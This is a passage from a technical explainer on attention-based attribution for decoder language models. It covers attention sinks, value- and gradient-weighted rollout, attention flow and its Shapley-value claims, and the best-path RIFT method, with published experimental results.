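Measuring λ corrects the share of a layer's update that rollout assigns to attention, but not how rollout divides that share among the tokens. Rollout divides it in proportion to the attention weights, and in most decoders much of the attention goes to a token that contributes very little. One correction weights each link by the size of the vector that passes along it. Another uses the link's effect on a particular output.

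### How much attention the sinks receive

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token an average attention weight above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and inputs of 64 tokens, they found attention sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. The sinks also appeared when the input was random tokens, so the first token's meaning can't be what attracts the attention.

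In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using 170 prompts and a stricter threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

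These figures are shares of heads, although the paper's introduction describes the last one as almost 80% of the attention. Rollout averages the heads, and the table implies that this average is at least about 0.63 (0.78 × 0.8) in the 405B model and 0.37 in the 8B model. If every token attends to the sink that much, even λ = 0.1 puts at least 99.97% of the rollout mass on token 1 in the 405B model and about 70% in the 8B model.

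Training on longer contexts seems to strengthen the sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens. The models trained with 128-token contexts had almost no sinks. Longer contexts produced more of them until the effect levelled off, while validation losses stayed comparable. These models are very different from one that accepts a million tokens, but the trend gives no reason to expect weak sinks in such a model.

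The sinks also appear in early layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low in the first layers and jumps around layer 2. The sinks therefore distort nearly every layer of the attention graph.

### Why a large weight can move so little

An attention weight scales a token's value vector (W_V's output, which W_O then maps back to the model's full dimension), but it doesn't measure that vector's length. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the value vectors of attention sinks with typical ones in the same head. The median ratio of sink length to typical length was between 0.05 and 0.30 across the models it covers.

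Gu and colleagues explain sinks as a place to put attention that a head doesn't need. Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the first token's key points in a direction close to other tokens' queries, which gives the token a high weight, while its value vector is short. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the key to the normalisation step. The first token's vector becomes very large in a few coordinates, and normalisation turns it into nearly the same vector whatever the text, which gives heads a fixed target.

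The best evidence for this explanation comes from small models of about 60 million parameters, which Gu and colleagues trained with a context of 2,048 tokens. They gave each head an extra trainable key and fixed its value vector at zero, so attention to it could not move any information. About 73% of heads then put more than 0.3 of their attention on the extra key, and none put that much on the first token. The validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the ordinary model. When they instead fixed the extra value vector at a large size, the attention returned to the first token.

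Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the model by limiting mixing. A deep network that blends tokens in every layer can end up with vectors that are hard to tell apart. Attending to a short value vector limits this blending because it leaves the attending token almost unchanged. The researchers show one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network without the start marker than with it.

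The two accounts are compatible, but Barbero and colleagues go further, suggesting that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which lets a head give little attention to every token. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 45% to 2.5%, while validation loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Models apparently need a way for a head to do nothing, which sinks provide under softmax.

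The theory behind the mixing argument also says something about rollout. Holding attention fixed, Barbero and colleagues prove a bound on how strongly the final vector of token j can respond to a small change in the input vector of token i:

response ≤ C^L · (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of their link weights)

L is the number of layers, and C is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a change. The sum is a rollout score, except that its links combine attention and the residual connection in slightly different proportions. Rollout is therefore an upper bound on influence, up to a constant. The bound can be far above the true value when the vectors on a path are short, as they are on every link from a sink.

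However, a model can still depend on a sink whose value vector is short. Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model with the start marker always first, then tested it without the marker on texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A removal test would therefore correctly rank the marker as the most important token in the prompt, but that ranking wouldn't help someone find which passage led to an answer.

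The rule about short vectors has exceptions. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that process several media, treats the sink's value as a bias that the head adds equally to every token. Turning the heads' outputs towards that value improved performance, so even a short vector can be useful. But a contribution that is the same for every token is unlikely to explain a particular answer.

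### Dropping the first token from the scores

The simplest way to correct for the attention sink at token 1 is to delete that token's score and rescale the rest. This works better than one might expect because, under a causal mask, token 1 attends only to itself, so no path from any other token passes through it. The sink takes attention mass from the other tokens but doesn't redistribute it among them.

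Suppose the sink receives a share s of every token's attention in every layer. The scores that remain after rescaling are then exactly those of a rollout without the sink, with the smaller attention share

λ′ = λ(1 − s) / (1 − λs)

With s = 0.63, the repair lowers the conventional λ = ½ to 0.27 and a measured λ of 0.1 to 0.04. The second reduction is too large. The measured λ is already low because heads that attend to the sink add little to the token's vector. Raw attention weights then give 63% of that small share to the sink, so attention to the sink reduces the other tokens' weights twice.

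The calculation also assumes that the first token is the only sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports sinks that form in the middle layers at later positions, such as tokens 1,120 and 2,768 of one input. In DeepSeek-14B, these tokens look ordinary until layer 22. After that they resemble the first token, with very long vectors in the residual connection and short value vectors. Secondary sinks are absent or weak in small base models. In other models, they can take attention mass from one passage and not another. Someone who removes only token 1 could mistake a secondary sink for an important token in the middle of the prompt.

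### Weighting links by what they carry

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Write f(xⱼ) for token j's vector after the value and output projections. For a single head, the contribution of token j to token i is

cᵢⱼ = ‖aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖

With several heads, one adds the vectors from all heads before taking the length, so that heads with opposite effects cancel. Using lengths is justified because the length of a head's output can't exceed the sum of the lengths of its attention-weighted vectors. If most of the attention goes to short vectors, the update is therefore small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) spells out this inequality for another type of language model.

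In 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the method to the residual connection and the normalisation step. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for encoders such as BERT, which normalise after adding the attention output to the incoming vector. The normalised result yᵢ splits into one transformed vector per token, plus a constant:

T_i(xⱼ) = (1/σᵢ) · N · Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ · fʰ(xⱼ), with N · xᵢ/σᵢ added when j = i

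σᵢ is the standard deviation by which the normalisation divides, and N is its linear part, which subtracts the mean and applies learned scaling factors. The split is exact for the given input because σᵢ comes from the actual run. The contribution is the length of T_i(xⱼ), and since the residual connection is part of the j = i term, rescaling each row to sum to one also sets the attention share. Most decoders normalise before the attention block instead. There, f acts on the already normalised vector and the residual term is plain xᵢ.

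Ferrando and colleagues object that length ignores direction. A long vector may point away from the result, or a few coordinates with extreme values may dominate its length. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each transformed vector comes to the whole output:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − T_i(xⱼ)‖₁), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens

Here ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, which gives extreme coordinates less weight than squaring them does. A vector's score is the amount by which it brings the sum closer to yᵢ, or zero if it moves it further away.

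This example uses the third token of the small decoder introduced at the start and leaves out normalisation. Suppose there is one head, the vectors have two coordinates, token 1 is a sink, and the third token's own incoming vector is (0.5, 1).

| Token | Attention weight | f(x) | What it adds to token 3 | Plain link (λ = ½) | Length-based link | ALTI link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.6 | (0, −0.1) | (0, −0.06) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 |
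| 2 | 0.1 | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 (with residual) | 0.3 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

With raw attention as the link weight, the link from the sink is six times as strong as the link from token 2. Measuring the length of each token's contribution vector reverses the order, with 0.2 for token 2 and 0.06 for the sink. ALTI gives the sink a weight of zero because the sink's small contribution points slightly away from the output vector, (0.96, 1.06).

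GlobEnc (Modarressi et al., 2022) combines the 2021 contributions with rollout and adds each layer's second normalisation step, which belongs to the feed-forward block. The contribution of token j to token i becomes the length of N′ · T_i(xⱼ)/σ′ᵢ, where N′ is the linear part of that step and σ′ᵢ is its divisor. Because σ′ᵢ scales all contributions to token i equally, it cancels when the row is normalised to sum to one. The added step therefore affects the weights only through its learned scaling factors, which can make some coordinates count much more than others.

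All of these methods leave out the feed-forward block, which can amplify a small contribution into the feature that decides the answer, or erase a large one. Rollout also multiplies one number per link, whereas the network multiplies matrices, so rollout can give a large weight to a long vector that the next layer's value projection maps to almost zero. The methods also treat the attention weights as fixed. If a word matters because it changes which passage a head attends to, but little of its own content reaches later layers, value weighting gives it little weight.

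The original tests of ALTI used encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) that process at most 512 tokens. Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. ALTI beat plain rollout and several gradient methods for all three models. Its lead was small on single sentences but clear on film and restaurant reviews of several sentences, which is encouraging for longer inputs. However, the result is weak evidence about decoders, because an encoder's attention doesn't all shift towards position 1 as a decoder's does.

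### Weighting links by their effect on the output

Like plain rollout, value weighting gives the same scores whether the word to explain is "doctor" or "nurse". Gradient weighting depends on the output being explained. Let y be the quantity to explain, usually a logit, which is the score a model gives a candidate next token before the final softmax turns scores into probabilities. Let gᵢ be the gradient of y with respect to the attention output at token i, which measures how y responds to a small change there through everything above it.

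If the attention weight aᵢⱼ rises by a small amount δ, the attention output at token i changes by δ · f(xⱼ), and y changes by δ · gᵢ · f(xⱼ). Therefore

∂y/∂aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

and multiplying by the weight gives gᵢ · (aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)). This is roughly how much y would fall if that link vanished and the other weights stayed as they were. The product already contains the value vector, so gradient weighting includes most of what value weighting corrects. A sink with a short value vector gets a small score unless its direction happens to matter a great deal for y.

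Chefer and colleagues built this product into a version of rollout in 2021. Their method runs the model forward, computes the gradient of y with respect to every attention matrix, and then goes through the layers from the bottom up:

1. In each head, multiply every attention weight by its gradient and set negative results to zero.
2. Average the results over the heads to get a matrix Ā.
3. Update the scores with R ← R + ĀR, starting from the identity matrix.

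After L layers, R equals (I + Ā_L) · … · (I + Ā₁). This is still a sum over paths, with the identity matrix representing the residual connection. For a decoder, the last row of R again holds the scores.

In the example, let the gradient at token 3 be (1, 0) for the logit of "doctor" and (1, −2) for that of "nurse".

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × gradient, "doctor" | Weight × gradient, "nurse" | Difference |
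|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The same attention weights now give a different map for each word. Token 2 lowers the score of "nurse", so the first step of the method sets that link to zero, as if the token had no effect. Keeping the negative sign would cause another problem, because two suppressing links in a row would multiply to a positive score. To find out why the model preferred "doctor", it is better to let y be the "doctor" logit minus the "nurse" logit. Token 2 then has the highest score, 0.24, and token 3, which supported both words equally, has a score of zero.

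The result depends on whether negative values are removed before or after the heads are combined. Chefer and colleagues' method removes them first. *DEX-AR* (2026), which adapts the method as a baseline for models that generate text about images, prints the update with the heads summed first. If one head gives a link 0.2 and another gives it −0.3, the original order leaves an average of 0.1 and the other order leaves zero. Two programs described as implementing the method can therefore give different weights to every link where the heads' values have opposite signs.

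### How the size of the gradients changes the result

Since Ā isn't rescaled, the size of the gradients determines how much weight longer paths get. If a row of Ā sums to s, the layer's effective attention share is s/(1 + s). Setting s = 1 in every layer gives the conventional λ = ½, and most of the score comes from paths with many hops. With s = 0.01 and 32 layers, single-hop paths contribute 0.32 in total and two-hop paths only 0.05.

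Small gradients thus protect the method from collapse, because they reduce the weight of paths with many hops, which carry the mass to the start. But this protection depends on the scale of y. Multiplying y by 100 doesn't change why the model produced it, yet it moves the calculation from the second case to the first. Explaining a probability instead of a logit has the opposite effect. For a candidate with probability p, the final softmax multiplies the gradient of its logit by p(1 − p), a factor that explaining the logit avoids. This factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the gradients are tiny when the model assigns an answer a very high probability.

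Saturated attention, where a weight is close to 0 or 1, can make gradient weighting fail, but only where the gradient passes down through the softmax of a higher layer. The slope of softmax at a weight a is a(1 − a), or about 0.001 at a = 0.999. The formula gᵢ · f(xⱼ) doesn't contain that slope for its own link, so a link with weight 0.999 can still have a large gradient. Suppose a prompt contains the record "river: M" and the model has to give the letter that belongs to "river". The word "river" in the record determines where a higher layer attends, and that layer copies "M". If the layer's attention is saturated, a tiny change to "river" barely affects it, so the gradient through this route is near zero, even though replacing the word could shift the attention to a different place.

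The method also counts some links twice. The gradient on a link low in the network already includes the effect of the links between it and y, so multiplying it by the weights of those links counts them again. On a path with two hops, the attention weight of the upper link enters twice, so a weight of 0.1 counts as 0.01. The method therefore underrates evidence that reaches the answer through an intermediate token.

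Gradients may also shrink or explode with depth, according to *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which prefers relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a fixed total backwards through the network. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) finds that backward gradients concentrate at attention sinks. In Chefer and colleagues' update, this could inflate the first token's link to itself, which multiplies that token's score again in every layer. Short value vectors would counteract this, and it's hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

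Later variants deal with some of these problems. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for vision-language models, rescales each row of the gradient-weighted matrix to sum to one, then weights the layers by the size of their gradients and by depth. The rescaling removes the dependence on units within a layer. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) optionally combines only the last few layers, which loses some of the trace but improves stability and speed. GMAR, as *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes it, uses gradients only to weight whole heads before an otherwise ordinary rollout. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) uses the simplest variant, which skips rollout and multiplies weights by gradients in the final layer alone.

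### What the decoder experiments found

The evidence on decoders is fragmentary. Jin and colleagues varied the link weights, but mainly for a score that follows only the best path from a token to the answer. They replaced words in prompts of at most 307 tokens and correlated the change in the output with each score. Seven of their data sets use synthetic lookup tasks and two use questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

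| Score | Synthetic tasks | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best path, plain attention | 0.52 to 0.63 | 0.68 and 0.67 |
| Best path, value-vector lengths | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.57 and 0.65 |
| Rollout, plain attention | 0.03 to 0.32 | 0.28 and 0.37 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 to 0.33 | not reported |

Value weighting didn't improve the best-path score, and on Wikipedia text it made the score somewhat worse. This is evidence that value weights aren't always better, but it is probably weaker evidence about rollout. No path from an ordinary word passes through the sink at token 1, so the problem that value weights are meant to solve mostly doesn't affect a score computed from one path at a time. In rollout, every token's score depends on how much mass the sinks have removed in each layer.

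Gradient × input multiplies each input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to it and uses no attention graph. On the synthetic tasks, it did about as well as plain rollout and far worse than the best path with plain attention. Gradients alone apparently don't solve the problem, but this test didn't measure how they would perform as link weights.

A second experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that better link weights can leave position artifacts in place when a score counts all paths. They computed a score called effective resistance, which counts all paths as rollout and flow do, on two kinds of graph. One used plain attention, and the other used the measured sensitivity of each token's vector after a block to every vector entering that block, which captures much more of the network. On 192 prompts for each of two Qwen3 models, the rank correlation between the score and closeness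 to the answer was −0.96 and −0.91 on the attention graph, and −0.99 and −0.98 on the sensitivity graph. Neither version predicted the effect of replacing words.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared gradient weighting with raw attention on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but without rollout. Their method, Grad-ELLM, uses the product gᵢ · (aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)) at the last position. It replaces the softmax weights with a less peaked version and sums the positive results over selected layers. The raw attention came from the last layer only.

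To compare methods, they randomly blanked out input tokens, with probabilities based on the scores, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They adjusted each method's scores so that all methods blanked out the same expected share of the input. Otherwise, a method could win just because its scores were higher on average, which changes how much text is left. One test blanks out the high-scoring tokens, so a larger change is better, while the other keeps them, so a smaller change is better. The five data sets range from single sentences to film reviews, which were about 160 words long, judging by the average of 80 words kept with random scores.

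| Average over five data sets (higher is better) | Raw attention | Grad-ELLM | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing high-scoring tokens, first model | 0.768 | 0.919 | 0.779 |
| Removing high-scoring tokens, second model | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| Keeping high-scoring tokens, first model | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.427 |
| Keeping high-scoring tokens, second model | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.365 |

Gradient weighting ranked first of nine methods in the test that removed tokens, but in the test that kept them it did slightly worse than raw attention in both models. Its large lead in the first row comes from one data set of yes-or-no questions. Without that set, raw attention averages 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Random scores also beat raw attention in the first row. The experiment shows at most a modest advantage for gradients, on short inputs and against a weak form of attention score.

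### Which weights suit long inputs

Plain attention weights are convenient, and there is so far little reason to replace them for a score based on the best path. They are hard to justify for rollout. Deleting the first token removes the largest attention sink, but a long prompt is more likely to contain others, and finding them requires looking at value vectors or at the tokens' unusually long residual vectors anyway.

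Value weights reveal short-vector sinks at any position. The simplest version multiplies each attention weight by ‖f(xⱼ)‖ and averages over the heads, which requires only one extra number per token and head in each layer. This version misses cancellation between heads. ALTI requires much more computation because it compares whole vectors for every pair of tokens. With a causal mask, a million tokens give about half a trillion pairs per layer, each with a vector of thousands of coordinates.

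Summing the lengths of contributions overstates a head's output, because the vectors partly cancel when added. The error grows with input length, so short tests would hardly reveal it. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens whose value vectors have length 1 and unrelated directions, the lengths of the contributions add up to 1, but the head's output has a length of about 1/√n. The sum therefore overstates the output by a factor of about 17 at 300 tokens and 1,000 at a million. Real value vectors cancel less than this, since *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* finds that those of ordinary tokens are either roughly at right angles or partly aligned. Still, the 2021 method, which uses the lengths to set attention's share, will overstate that share on a long input.

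The remedy is to use the lengths only for dividing attention's share among the tokens and to measure the share separately:

link from j to i = λ · cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ, with 1 − λ added when j = i

where c leaves out the residual connection. This also avoids charging the other tokens twice for the sink. The results of Herasimchyk and colleagues for models with rotary encoding support a similar combination, but only for averages over many texts.

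Of the three, only gradient weights can explain a particular output word, or a preference for one word over another, and they already include the value vectors. However, they require a backward pass through every attention matrix for each output explained, and they are weakest on words that steer attention without being copied, which may be common in retrieval from long documents. Value-weighted links with a measured λ are therefore the more practical starting point for rollout on a long prompt. Gradients are worth the extra computation when the question is about a specific alternative, such as why a model gave one date from a contract and not another.

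## Combining paths: sum, maximum flow or the single best route

Once λ and the link weights are fixed, the remaining step is to turn the links into one score per token. Most tokens have an enormous number of paths to the answer. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Flow treats the weights as capacities and finds the most that a token's paths can carry together. A third rule scores a token by its best path alone.

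In an encoder, every input token has the same number of paths to the answer position, so a rule that counts paths favours no position. Under a causal mask, earlier tokens have more paths than later ones, and the choice of rule can determine how the tokens rank.

### How many paths a token has

A path that starts d positions before the answer has to cover those d positions in L layers. In each layer it can stay at its token or move any distance towards the answer. The number of ways to split d positions into L steps, some of which may be zero, is

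C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

or the number of ways to choose L − 1 items from d + L − 1. In a 28-layer decoder, the count rises from about 3 × 10²⁷ for a token 100 positions back to about 10¹³⁴ for a token a million positions back.

Jin and colleagues calculate the result of each rule for these numbers, assuming every link has the same weight c and the model has at least two layers.

| Rule | Score of a token d positions before the answer | Advantage of a token 1,000,000 back over one 100 back (28 layers) |
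|---|---|---|
| Rollout | c^L · C(d + L − 1, L − 1) | about 10¹⁰⁶ times |
| Flow | c · (d + 1) | about 9,900 times |
| Best single path | c / L | none |

Rollout adds the same product, c^L, once per path, so its score grows roughly as the 27th power of the distance. Flow grows only linearly because its paths have to share links. Exactly d + 1 links lead from the token to positions that can still reach the answer, and together they can carry c · (d + 1). That much does get through, since each of these links can start a separate path that moves in the first layer, waits, and moves to the answer position in the last. The best-path score is constant because every path consists of L identical links. (The c/L in the table comes from the particular score that Jin and colleagues use, which is explained below.)

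Equal weights are a reference case that no real model matches. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so a token that reads a million others must give most of them tiny weights, which offsets many of the extra paths. A token's link to itself is also far stronger than a typical attention link because it includes the residual connection. With uniform attention and λ = 0.1, rollout gave the middle of an input nearly half of an even share, far from what a 27th power would give.

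Path counts also affect rollout in real attention graphs. Jin and colleagues cut off the graphs of two 28-layer Qwen3 models after a few layers, using prompts of at most about 300 tokens, and correlated the scores with closeness to the answer. For rollout, the average correlation was 0.59 with two layers and −0.66 with all 28, so it favoured late tokens in a shallow graph and early tokens in a deep one. The number of paths that carry substantial weight also depends on how widely each token spreads its attention, so depth isn't the only cause.

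### Why flow returns the order of the tokens

For flow, the fact that attention weights sum to one leads to a more exact account. Everything that reaches the answer has to enter the answer position through a link in the top layer. Flow that starts at token s can only use the links from position s onwards, because it can't move backwards. If t is the answer position, the flow from s is therefore at most

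Â_L(t, s) + Â_L(t, s + 1) + … + Â_L(t, t)

Jin and colleagues found that flow exactly equalled this limit in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. Token 1's flow also equals the limit in the three-layer version of the small decoder, where it is 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.65 = 1.00.

When flow reaches the limit, each step towards the start adds a non-negative term to the formula, so an earlier token can never score below a later one. This is why flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. The difference between two neighbouring scores is the weight that the answer position gives the earlier token in the top layer, and the other 27 layers have no effect on the scores.

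The position correction of Metzger and colleagues doesn't solve this. Their requirement that equal links give equal scores means dividing by d + 1, as the table shows. But with the conventional λ of ½, the answer position's link to itself is at least ½, so a flow that reaches the limit always lies between ½ and 1. After division, a token 99 positions back scores at least 0.005, while any token 200 or more positions back scores less than 0.005, regardless of how the model used it. The correction therefore replaces a bias towards the start with a bias towards the end. Jin and colleagues didn't test normalised flow, but this arithmetic makes it unlikely to work on a million tokens.

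### The claim that flows are Shapley values

There was a theoretical argument for flow that rollout lacked. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that flow scores divide credit among the input tokens as the Shapley value does. The Shapley value is the average of what a participant adds to the result over all the orders in which participants could join. A participant that never changes the result gets zero, and two that always have the same effect get equal scores.

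In their version, the participants are tokens in one layer and the result is the total flow through the network. One maximum-flow calculation covers all the tokens, and each token's score is the flow that leaves it. They reason that blocking one token removes exactly its own flow, since tokens in the same layer don't feed one another. They also note that the total flow may reflect the model's confidence, but not whether the prediction is correct.

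Metzger and colleagues show that the proof fails when tokens compete for capacity further up. Suppose two tokens each have a link of capacity 0.5 to the same node, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone delivers 0.5, and so do both together. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley value of each is 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm may instead send everything through one token and return 0.5 and 0.

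Metzger and colleagues instead propose running a separate calculation for each token, as in the original method, and defining a group's result as the sum of its members' flows. The scores are then Shapley values by definition, a result they call trivial. Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values this way, including rollout scores or random numbers, so the property is no reason to trust the scores.

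In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) raise a second problem with the single joint calculation, which is that more than one flow usually achieves the maximum total. In the three-layer decoder, token 1 alone can supply the full 1.00, which gives scores of (1, 0, 0). If each token's flow instead goes straight up and changes position only in the last layer, the total is still 1.00 but the scores are (0.3, 0.05, 0.65). Both answers are optimal, and so is any weighted average of them. For each of their graphs, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also built an equivalent version with the links reversed, and the same solver gave the two versions different token scores every time.

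Their remedy is a log barrier, a standard tool for optimisation problems with limits. Instead of maximising the total flow alone, their method maximises

total flow + μ · Σ (log f + log(u − f))

where the sum runs over all links, f is the flow on a link, u is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall steeply when a link is nearly empty or nearly full, so the solution spreads the flow out, and only one solution is optimal. In the example of Metzger and colleagues, each token gets about 0.25. The barrier thus makes the scores reproducible. The accompanying Shapley proof, however, again defines the result of a group as the sum of its members' scores, so it has the same weakness as before.

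Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested their method on BERT classifiers, which read at most 512 tokens, with five data sets of reviews and news. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, from 10% to 90% of the input, and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. Averaged over the data sets, the fall was 0.30 for rollout, 0.34 for raw attention and 0.36 for flow with plain attention. Flow with gradient-weighted links reached 0.44, the best result, although two other methods did better on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. AttCAT, a gradient-based method without a flow calculation, averaged 0.40, so most of the improvement seems to come from the gradients. The tests include no version without the barrier, so they don't show what it adds apart from a unique answer. They also don't cover the causal mask that makes flow fail, because BERT is an encoder and has no such mask.

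### Following only the best path

RIFT, the method of Jin and colleagues, treats the attention graph as an electrical network in which each link's resistance is one divided by its weight, and resistances add up along a path. A token's score is one divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance path to the answer. With equal links, the score is the c/L in the table above. With real attention weights, having many mediocre paths doesn't raise an early token's score, because only the path with the lowest resistance counts.

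Nobody has to list the paths to find the best one. A shortest-path calculation handles all the tokens at once:

1. At the top of the graph, give the answer position a cost of 0 and every other position an infinite cost.
2. Go down one layer. For each token j, consider every token i that can read it, add the resistance 1/Â(i, j) to the cost already found for i, and keep the smallest total.
3. Repeat down to the input, then take one divided by each token's final cost.

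Storing the choice made at each step also recovers the path, which shows the layers where information moved. The calculation gives the following results for the small two-layer decoder.

| Token | Cost after the top layer | Cost after both layers | Best path | RIFT score | Rollout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1 → 1 → 3 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 20 | 21.33 | 2 → 2 → 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
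| 3 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

RIFT ranks token 3 above token 1, and rollout does the reverse. Token 1 has two fairly strong paths, which rollout adds together, while token 3 has a single path stronger than either.

Adding resistances also treats indirect evidence differently from multiplying weights. Suppose the answer position attends directly to a fact with a weight of 0.0001, and also reaches it through a summary sentence, over two links with weights of 0.01 each. With λ = ½, the direct link has a resistance of 20,000 and the two indirect links add up to 400, so RIFT ranks the detour far ahead. Multiplication gives 0.00005 for the direct path and 0.000025 for the detour, which puts the direct path slightly ahead. (Both comparisons leave out the residual links, which add little here.) In the experiments described next, choosing the best path by multiplication did worse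 than RIFT on seven of nine data sets, by 0.04 to 0.10 in rank correlation.

### How well the best path predicts replacement effects

Jin and colleagues first expected effective resistance to predict influence, but it tracked position instead, so they turned to the best path. Before measuring any effects on new prompts, they froze the code and set the sample sizes and a rule for success. The rule required RIFT to beat rollout, flow and simple closeness to the answer in every data set.

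The new data consist of 576 prompts for four models. In 448 of them, the model searches a list of records such as "river: M" and answers with one letter. These prompts are 129 to 298 tokens long. Some tasks require one record, some require a chain of two, and in others a key appears twice and the model must give its first value. In the other 128 prompts, the answer is a single word from a Wikipedia paragraph, and the longest prompt has 307 tokens. In each prompt, Jin and colleagues picked 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind. They measured the effect of each replacement as the change in the gap between the logits of the right letter and an unused letter for the letter tasks, and as the change in the log-probability of the answer for the Wikipedia questions.

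The table gives average rank correlations between each score and the size of these effects. The values for the three simpler scores come from subtracting published differences and can be off by 0.01. In the interleaved layout, unrelated prose separates the records. In the mixed layout, the unrelated prose forms a block before the records for two of the three tasks.

| Data set | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to the answer |
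|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base, mixed | 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base, interleaved | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, interleaved | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mixed | 0.52 | 0.29 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, interleaved | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
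| Qwen3-1.7B, Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.10 |

RIFT won all 27 comparisons. Its correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 are closer to the highest achievable values than they look, because a single random replacement is a noisy measurement. Two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, and RIFT predicted one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. For a question about what kind of animal appeared to be piloting a boat, RIFT ranked the answer, "monkey", first among the 12 words. Across the Wikipedia questions, it ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for the other. No simpler score ranked the answer first in more than 13.

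It's less clear how much of this success comes from tracing paths. For the token that holds the answer, the best path was a single jump in 94% to 100% of prompts. The information stays at its token, moves once to the answer position and stays there. In the three Qwen3 models, 87% of the jumps on the synthetic tasks happened at one particular layer. A much simpler score, the largest attention weight from the answer position to a token in any layer, came within 0.05 of RIFT in the two data sets for the base model but trailed by up to 0.20 elsewhere.

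Only 34 prompts required a chain of two records. On these, RIFT scored 0.68, rollout −0.03 and flow −0.50. But a baseline that used only closeness to the answer scored 0.50, because the relevant records came right before the question. So these prompts are a poor test of whether RIFT can follow information through an intermediate token, which is the ability someone would want on a long document.

On the synthetic tasks, a method can also score well partly by finding the right record. A label that only marks which tokens belong to the relevant records correlates with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT on the same data sets. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation drops to between 0.19 and 0.33. Their effects are small and noisy, so a high correlation wasn't possible, but RIFT is evidently better at finding the decisive passage than at estimating the effects of the other tokens.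 On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT beat this kind of label, which reached 0.61 and 0.60.

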